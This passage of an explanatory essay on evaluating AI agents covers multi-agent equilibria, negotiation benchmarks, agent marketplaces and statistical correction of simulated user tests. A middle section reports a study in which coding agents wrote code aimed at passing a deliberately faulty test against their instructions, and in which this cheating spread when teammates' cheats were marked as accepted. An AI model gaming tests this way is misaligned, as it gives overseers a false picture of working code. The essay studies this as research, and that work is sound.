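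The algorithm in the proof is too slow for large games, so Zhao and colleagues use reinforcement learning in practice. Each counterpart learns to maximise

(wᵢ · uᵢ − u₀) / (1 + wᵢ)

where u₀ is the agent's payoff and wᵢ is the weight on the counterpart's own payoff. If a counterpart could gain more than a chosen amount ε by switching to another action, its weight should rise so that it pays more attention to its own interests. Otherwise its weight falls and it concentrates on harming the agent. (The published pseudocode moves the weight in the opposite direction, apparently because of a sign error.)

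### Counterparts who are not fully rational

The amount ε also allows for imperfect rationality, since a counterpart in an approximate equilibrium may miss a gain of up to ε. For the agent that gives its whole order to the cheaper seller, the worst value becomes 10 − 8ε, for ε up to 1. This is 8 when ε = 0.25 and 2 when ε = 1, because both sellers can then keep their prices high. The guarantee of 10 depends on sellers cutting their prices to earn 10 instead of 9, and real sellers may not do this for such a small gain.

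Approximate equilibria also cover counterparts whose payoffs differ slightly from the evaluator's estimates, and even counterparts who accept a loss now to build a reputation. But for counterparts building a reputation, Zhao and colleagues' proof requires an ε at least as large as the biggest payoff in the game, so the set of approximate equilibria excludes very little. These counterparts include sellers who keep prices high because they fear a price war, so this gap is important for anyone testing agents in markets.

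### The tax experiment

In Zhao and colleagues' largest experiment, the agent sets taxes in a simulated economy where taxpayers gather resources, trade and decide how much to work. The agent's score is equality multiplied by productivity. They trained one tax policy with ordinary simulated taxpayers and another against bad equilibria, then tested both with taxpayers who were more or less averse to risk, or who acted more randomly. The "formula" in the table is a method from economic theory for estimating the best tax rates.

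| Taxpayers in the test | No taxes | Formula | Ordinary training | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 326 | 381 | 386 | 375 |
| Much less risk-averse | 527 | 597 | 628 | 646 |
| Slightly less risk-averse | 427 | 487 | 515 | 514 |
| More risk-averse | 162 | 189 | 123 | 164 |
| More random | 248 | 265 | 267 | 266 |
| Much more random | 112 | 127 | 129 | 131 |

The 15% improvement in the paper's abstract matches the comparison with no taxes in the first row. Worst-case training helped most with the more risk-averse taxpayers, where ordinary training did worse than having no taxes. With these taxpayers, the formula scored 189 and Zhao and colleagues' policy scored 164, with a standard error of 9. This contradicts their statement that the policy was within a standard error of the best result for every type of taxpayer.

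The experiment also used an ε of −30. A negative ε sets a stricter condition than an ordinary equilibrium, because following the pattern must beat every fixed action by a margin, as the sellers' coin toss does by 0.5. The theory of approximate equilibria therefore does not explain the policy's success with unfamiliar taxpayers, which is an experimental finding. A smaller game with three counterparts used a positive ε of 50. When the counterparts wanted to harm the agent, the agent with worst-case training averaged −53 and the one with ordinary training averaged −232.

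All of these counterparts were reinforcement learners with known payoffs. To use the idea with language models, an evaluator could search over the counterparts' instructions, as Wang, Politi and colleagues did for a single bargaining opponent. The search would have to reject any set of instructions if one counterpart could gain more than ε by following different instructions. Each check needs its own batch of simulations, so the computation required would rise quickly with the number of counterparts.

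### Ten parties making binding promises

Each of the buying agent's sellers makes one choice, but in a long negotiation every deal changes what the remaining parties can agree on. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game. Each player has a list of actions it can promise to take, and it cannot withdraw a promise. Combinations of promises achieve goals that some players want and others oppose. Players take turns choosing a partner and making an offer, and they receive payoffs only at the end of the game.

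The difficulty is judging what a half-finished set of promises is worth. Benac and colleagues compared three simple methods, none of which uses a language model. The first counts only the immediate payoff. The second is cautious and assumes that the good goals will be achieved anyway, so it mostly checks a new promise for harm. The third assumes that other players will carry out credible threats, so it secures progress early. The table shows the ten players' total gain over not negotiating, when their interests mostly conflict and when they mostly agree.

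| Goals are mostly | Interests | Immediate payoff | Cautious | Expects threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Conflict | 14.5 | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| Mixed | Agree | 9.1 | −49.5 | −13.5 |
| Harmful | Conflict | 5.7 | 12.4 | −185.8 |
| Harmful | Agree | 4.4 | 3.1 | −2.9 |
| Beneficial | Conflict | 46.9 | −260.5 | 53.7 |
| Beneficial | Agree | 3.1 | −252.6 | −3.9 |

When the players' interests conflicted, each method was best for one kind of goal. When their interests aligned, counting the immediate payoff was best for all three kinds, although the cautious method did best in a further set of games with tempting offers that had large hidden downsides. A developer who tested only with cooperative players could easily conclude that thinking ahead is unnecessary.

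Benac and colleagues say that the choice of method matters less when interests agree. This is clearly true when most goals are harmful, where the gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 198 points to 7. But when goals are mixed, the gap grows from 49 to 59, though the cautious method's results are very noisy. The best gains are also smaller when interests agree, probably because players who want the same things do many of them without negotiating.

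The "real negotiation data" are position papers from an exercise in which people played countries at a climate conference. GPT-5.2 helped convert the papers into five games, in which most goals were beneficial and interests conflicted. As in the matching artificial games, the method that expects threats had the highest gain, at 26.6, followed by the method based on immediate payoff, at 18.9. The standard errors are 9.8 and 7.6, so the order of these two is uncertain. The cautious method again did badly, at −82.7.

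These scores add up everyone's gains, so a method could score well while one player loses. To learn how a particular agent will do, an evaluator would have to report that agent's payoff separately and vary the methods the other nine players use.

### Re-running a market of agents

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) based its agents on real people's preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Each employee's Claude agent then pitched, haggled and made deals for them on an open trading floor. The employees also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could score how well their agents represented them.

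After a five-minute chat, the agents ranked 61% of pairs of books the same way as the people they represented. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would get 50%. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about those people. An evaluator who invents preferences and gives them to the agents in full would miss this problem.

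Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

Such re-runs can keep the books and the people's rankings the same, so if results differ by more than chance, the new models or instructions must be the reason. Dozens of repeats show how large the chance differences are. They can also reveal more than one stable outcome, if the evaluator publishes the spread of results. If half the runs of the two-seller market ended at 10 and half at 2, no run would have ended near the average of 6. Each run of a trading floor counts as only one observation, however many deals it contains, because every deal changes which books are left for everyone else.

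Zhao and colleagues' method searches for bad equilibria, but re-runs do not. If similar models always drift towards the same outcome, a thousand re-runs will produce only that outcome. Recorded preferences also stay fixed, whereas people who disliked their first book might brief their agents more carefully next time or stop taking part. The finding that models matter more than instructions applies only to the range of models and instructions that Anthropic tried.

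Whether a re-run changes one agent or all of them also matters. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an earlier marketplace for 69 employees, some people's agents ran on a stronger model than others'. Baronchelli reports that in two simulated runs the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. The buyer paid the extra $27, so giving everybody the stronger agent would not make everybody $27 better off. Market size can matter too. In Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation of agents buying and selling, performance got worse as the market grew.

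### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's teammates can change its behaviour even when they aren't bargaining with it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

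When agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' code, with each piece labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

If each of 16 agents has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. If the file then labels that cheat as accepted and the other rates hold, about two-thirds of the agents will cheat in the next round. In a team of four, the chance that at least one cheats in the first round is only 25%, so a test with a small team can also make an agent look too safe.

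The presence of teammates was only one cause of the cheating. The team instructions also included a sentence explaining that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. A more careful single-agent test would therefore have exposed much of the weakness in gpt-5.6-luna. The effect of the teammates is clearer when only the number of accepted cheats in the file changes.

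| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Almost all of gpt-4.1's cheating came after a teammate's cheat had appeared. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026), an engineer planted an approved cheat in a code project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied or removed the cheat. This was a small check, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the results may depend on the version and the setting.

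Catching a cheat did not fully remove its influence on later agents. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file cheated too. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. A teammate's warning worked much better before a cheat was accepted. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% cheated when the file labelled it as accepted.

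Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose only to 12%. On a second problem nobody copied the cheater, so the 30% does not hold for every problem. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Part of that gap may come from the problems, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will also tempt its neighbours.

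All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results are still strong evidence that some agents look much safer alone than they are in a group. Many of the teammates were only entries in a file. When the file presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. An evaluator can therefore test for this weakness with just one agent and a planted record, but needs a live group to measure how often the first cheat occurs and how far it spreads.

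## How far can a small human sample correct a simulation?

Evaluators trust a simulator because its results have matched people's. The argument for accepting only tests with people as evidence about people is that this match covers only the agent, tasks and people compared. Every new version of the agent therefore needs its own test with people, and an evaluator who has run that test already has the answer without the simulator.

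In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios with help from either one of three language models or any source they liked. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the group who chose their own sources. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures. The researchers recommend systematic testing with human users before any public release in healthcare.

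Tests with people are expensive, mainly because results vary widely between conversations. If an agent succeeds in 64 of 100 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 55% to 73%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point improvement, an evaluator needs about 1,400 conversations with each version. At $5 per conversation, the comparison costs $14,000. The same number of simulated conversations would cost about $420 at τ²-bench's prices.

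Tests with real users are also slow. Companies usually compare versions of a product in A/B tests, which show each version to a different group of users. These tests can take weeks, according to Hut and Masoero (2026) in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*. Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*, say they involve hundreds of thousands or even millions of interactions. Comparisons with real users are also difficult to repeat, according to Zhou, Hsu and colleagues.

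Tests can also harm participants, since a sick person who follows an untested agent's bad advice may get worse. This is a good reason to use written scenarios. But participants are then acting a part, which makes the test less like real use. They may, for example, describe symptoms differently from someone in pain.

### Why resemblance is not enough

Hullman and colleagues compare two ways of using language models in place of people. In the heuristic approach, researchers show that simulated answers resemble human ones in some studies, then treat the two as interchangeable in related studies. In statistical calibration, they also collect human answers in the new study and use them to correct the simulated ones.

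A simulation that reproduces many human results can still mislead researchers, because it may also produce effects that people did not show. Hullman and colleagues cite a project in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in 156 published experiments, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people.

Simulated answers can safely replace human ones only if the two also match on new questions, which they may not do if the model's training data included the old questions. The simulator's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the researcher is comparing. Suppose two refund agents each succeed with 65% of real customers, but a simulator puts them at 68% and 62%. Its average error is zero, yet it shows a six-point difference that does not exist. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled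 90% of cases correctly, but the 95% intervals based on its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Nobody can rule out such errors without human results for the same comparison. Hullman and colleagues therefore consider the heuristic approach unsuitable for confirming a claim about people. They are more open to using simulations to decide what to test with people, but warn that even a small bias can produce false leads when real effects are small.

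### Correcting a success rate

The best-known form of calibration is prediction-powered inference. Suppose the refund shop runs its agent on 1,000 tasks with a simulated customer, and the agent succeeds in 78%. The shop then picks 100 of these tasks at random and has people play the customer. On those 100 paired tasks, the agent succeeds 77% of the time with the simulated customer and 64% of the time with people. The simulator is therefore about 13 points too generous, and the corrected estimate is

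78% + (64% − 77%) = 65%

In symbols, with N simulated tasks and n paired ones, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

where f is the simulated result on a task and Y is the human one. The first term has an expected value of E[f] and the second of E[Y] − E[f], so they add up to E[Y], the true success rate with people. This holds however bad the simulator is. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the difference estimator, as Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, point out.

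The guarantee holds only if the paired tasks are a random sample of all the tasks and the people represent the customers the shop cares about. The shop must also not have used the human results to build or adjust the simulator.

Removing the bias does not make the estimate precise. Its variance is approximately

σ_f² / N + (σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f) / n

where σ_f and σ_Y are the standard deviations of the simulated and human results, and ρ is the correlation between them across tasks. If ρ is 0.3, the standard error is about 5.5 points. The 100 human conversations alone have a standard error of 4.8 points, so in this example the simulation makes the estimate worse.

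### How much the simulation adds

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the simulation a weight, λ:

human average + λ · (simulated average on all tasks − simulated average on paired tasks)

With λ = 1 this is the estimate above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulation. When N is much larger than n, the variance is

(σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n

which is lowest when λ = ρσ_Y/σ_f. Substituting that value gives

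(1 − ρ²) · σ_Y² / n

The human sample alone has a variance of σ_Y²/n, and adding the simulation multiplies this by 1 − ρ². In the shop's case, λ is about a third and the estimate is 64.3%. With ρ = 0.3, the factor is 0.91, so 100 human trials combined with the simulation give about the same precision as 100/0.91, or about 110, human trials alone.

| Correlation | What 100 human trials are worth | Narrowing of the interval |
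|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 133 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 196 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 526 | 56% |

High correlations are hard to reach because the outcome of a single conversation depends partly on luck. Even with a perfect simulator, if the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, one simulated run per task has a correlation of only 0.33 with a single human result. Combining those runs with 100 human trials gives an estimate about as precise as 113 human trials alone. Averaging five runs per task raises the correlation to 0.49 and the equivalent to 131 trials. With unlimited runs, the limits are 0.58 and 150 trials. Running each task several times therefore helps, and a low correlation does not prove that the simulator is bad.

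Measured gains are mostly small. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones was as useful as having at most 11,275 human decisions, and that the gains for two social surveys were up to 14%. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a gain of nearly 50% in one setting. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues paired real robot trials with simulated ones that had matching objects and starting positions, and needed 20–25% fewer real trials as a result.

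The improvement over an uncorrected simulation can be far larger. Hut and Masoero's simulated customers exaggerated the effects in 67 past marketing experiments. Calibration on data from an earlier period cut the squared error by a factor of about 77, after allowing for measurement noise.

Very small human samples bring another problem, because the evaluator also has to estimate λ from them. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed results, the simulation helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 human trials and 0.10 with 100. Using the same trials to choose λ and calculate the interval also tends to make the interval too narrow. To correct this, the evaluator can split the trials in half, use each half to choose λ for the other, and average the two estimates. This raises the required correlation to 0.35 with 20 trials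 and 0.14 with 100, so a simulator with a correlation of 0.3 would make a 20-trial estimate slightly worse.

### A field study of software agents

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) applied the method to OpenHands, an open-source agent that writes and repairs software. More than 15,000 people used it for their own work in over 36,000 sessions. After each piece of work, a prompt in the chat window let them rate it from one to five stars, and they rated 1,747 sessions.

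The study predicted the ratings that real users would have given in the other sessions. It had no simulated users. The researchers trained a random forest model on 15 features of a session, such as the user's mood, signs that the agent had misunderstood, and whether anyone had saved the code to a shared project. They then randomly assigned conversations to different versions of the agent. The table gives the change in average rating, with 95% intervals.

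| Change to the agent | Ratings alone | With predicted ratings | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | 5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) | 26% |
| Showing users a plan | 5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | 3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) | 65% |
| Different memory setting | 3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | 5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) | 5.5% |

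The intervals narrowed by 39.5% on average, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of the predictions. The random forest's predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with the real ratings on sessions held out from training, enough to narrow an interval by about 4%. A narrowing of 61.5% would need a correlation of about 0.92. Logistic regression, a simpler model, had a correlation of 0.24 and narrowed the intervals by 3–6%, roughly what the formula gives.

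A likely explanation is that the correction used the forest's predictions for sessions it had trained on. A random forest can nearly memorise its training data, so its errors there are much smaller than on new data. Chen and colleagues used held-out predictions to measure accuracy but do not state whether they also used them in the correction. When Song and colleagues trained a model of house prices partly on the same prices they later used for the correction, some of the 90% intervals contained the true value only about half the time.

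If the true narrowing was about 4%, the benefits of Claude Sonnet 4 over its predecessor and of showing a plan are no longer statistically significant. Users' preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5 is better supported, because it was significant from the ratings alone.

GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven matching kinds of task. For writing code from scratch, GPT-5 scored 19% higher on the benchmark and 17.9% lower in user ratings. Chen and colleagues report a negative correlation between the benchmark differences and the user differences, given as −0.18 in a table and −0.11 in the text. However, the seven pairs of figures in their table give about +0.3, and with so few pairs none of these values is distinguishable from zero. The ratings show that a benchmark lead did not guarantee happier users, but they don't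 show that users tended to prefer the model that did worse on benchmarks.

### Where the correction fails

If the human sample comes from the wrong population, the correction will be wrong. Suppose the refund shop uses its own staff as the human customers. They know the policy and write complete messages, so the agent succeeds with 74% of the staff on the paired tasks. The corrected estimate is 75%, ten points too high. Song and colleagues made expensive houses two to ten times as likely to enter the sample with known prices. Every method they tried became biased, including the one that used only the known prices.

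Reweighting the results by customer group can correct some nonresponse bias, but it may fail if people's decision to respond depends on how the conversation went. In the OpenHands study, only about 5% of sessions received a rating, and those sessions tended to have more user messages. The people who gave up early may have been the least satisfied and the least likely to rate the agent.

A correction also goes out of date, because the 13 points apply to one agent, one simulator and one group of people at one time, and any of these can change after release. The interval does not account for such changes. Repeating a few paired tasks each month would help, but 25 pairs have a standard error of about 11 points, so only a large change would be detectable.

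Rare harms are the hardest to correct for. If the agent leaks a customer's address in one conversation in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 human trials will include no leak. If the simulated conversations include none either, every number in the formula is zero, and so are the estimated rate and its usual standard error. But 100 trials without a leak only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3%. Badithela and colleagues use intervals that remain valid for small samples, which avoids the false certainty but doesn't make up for the lack of observed leaks.

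### Which tasks people should repeat

Having people repeat only the tasks that look most interesting, such as those the agent failed in simulation, can distort the correction. In the shop's example, a correlation of 0.3 implies that the agent succeeds with people on about 73% of the tasks it passed in simulation and 38% of those it failed. If people repeated only the passed tasks, the simulated success rate of 78% would be corrected to 78 + (73 − 100), or 51%. If they repeated only the failed tasks, it would be corrected to 78 + (38 − 0), or 116%, which is impossible.

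The safest method is the one Badithela and colleagues used: list all the tasks, then draw the ones for real trials uniformly at random. Drawing some tasks more often is also valid, provided that the evaluator fixes each task's probability πᵢ in advance, makes sure that none is zero, and weights the corrections accordingly:

(1/N) Σ [fᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ) · (Yᵢ − fᵢ)]

Rᵢ is 1 if people repeated task i and 0 if they did not. A repeated task that had a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times, because it represents itself and four similar tasks that people did not repeat.

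People should repeat a larger share of the tasks on which the simulator's error varies most. Suppose 800 of the shop's tasks are routine and 200 are disputes, and the difference between human and simulated results has a standard deviation of 0.3 for routine tasks and 0.6 for disputes. The best way to split 100 human trials is in proportion to each group's number of tasks times its standard deviation, which gives 67 routine tasks and 33 disputes. Compared with an 80/20 split based only on the number of tasks, this lowers the variance of the estimate by 10%, about as much as using a simulator whose results have a correlation of 0.3 with human results. The shop can estimate the standard deviations from a small pilot, and a poor guess will make the result less precise without biasing it.

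As with simulated partners, it is better to spread the conversations over more people, with fewer each. If two results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, then 100 conversations with ten people, ten each, give only as much information as about 53 conversations with different people, and most simulators can't make up that loss.
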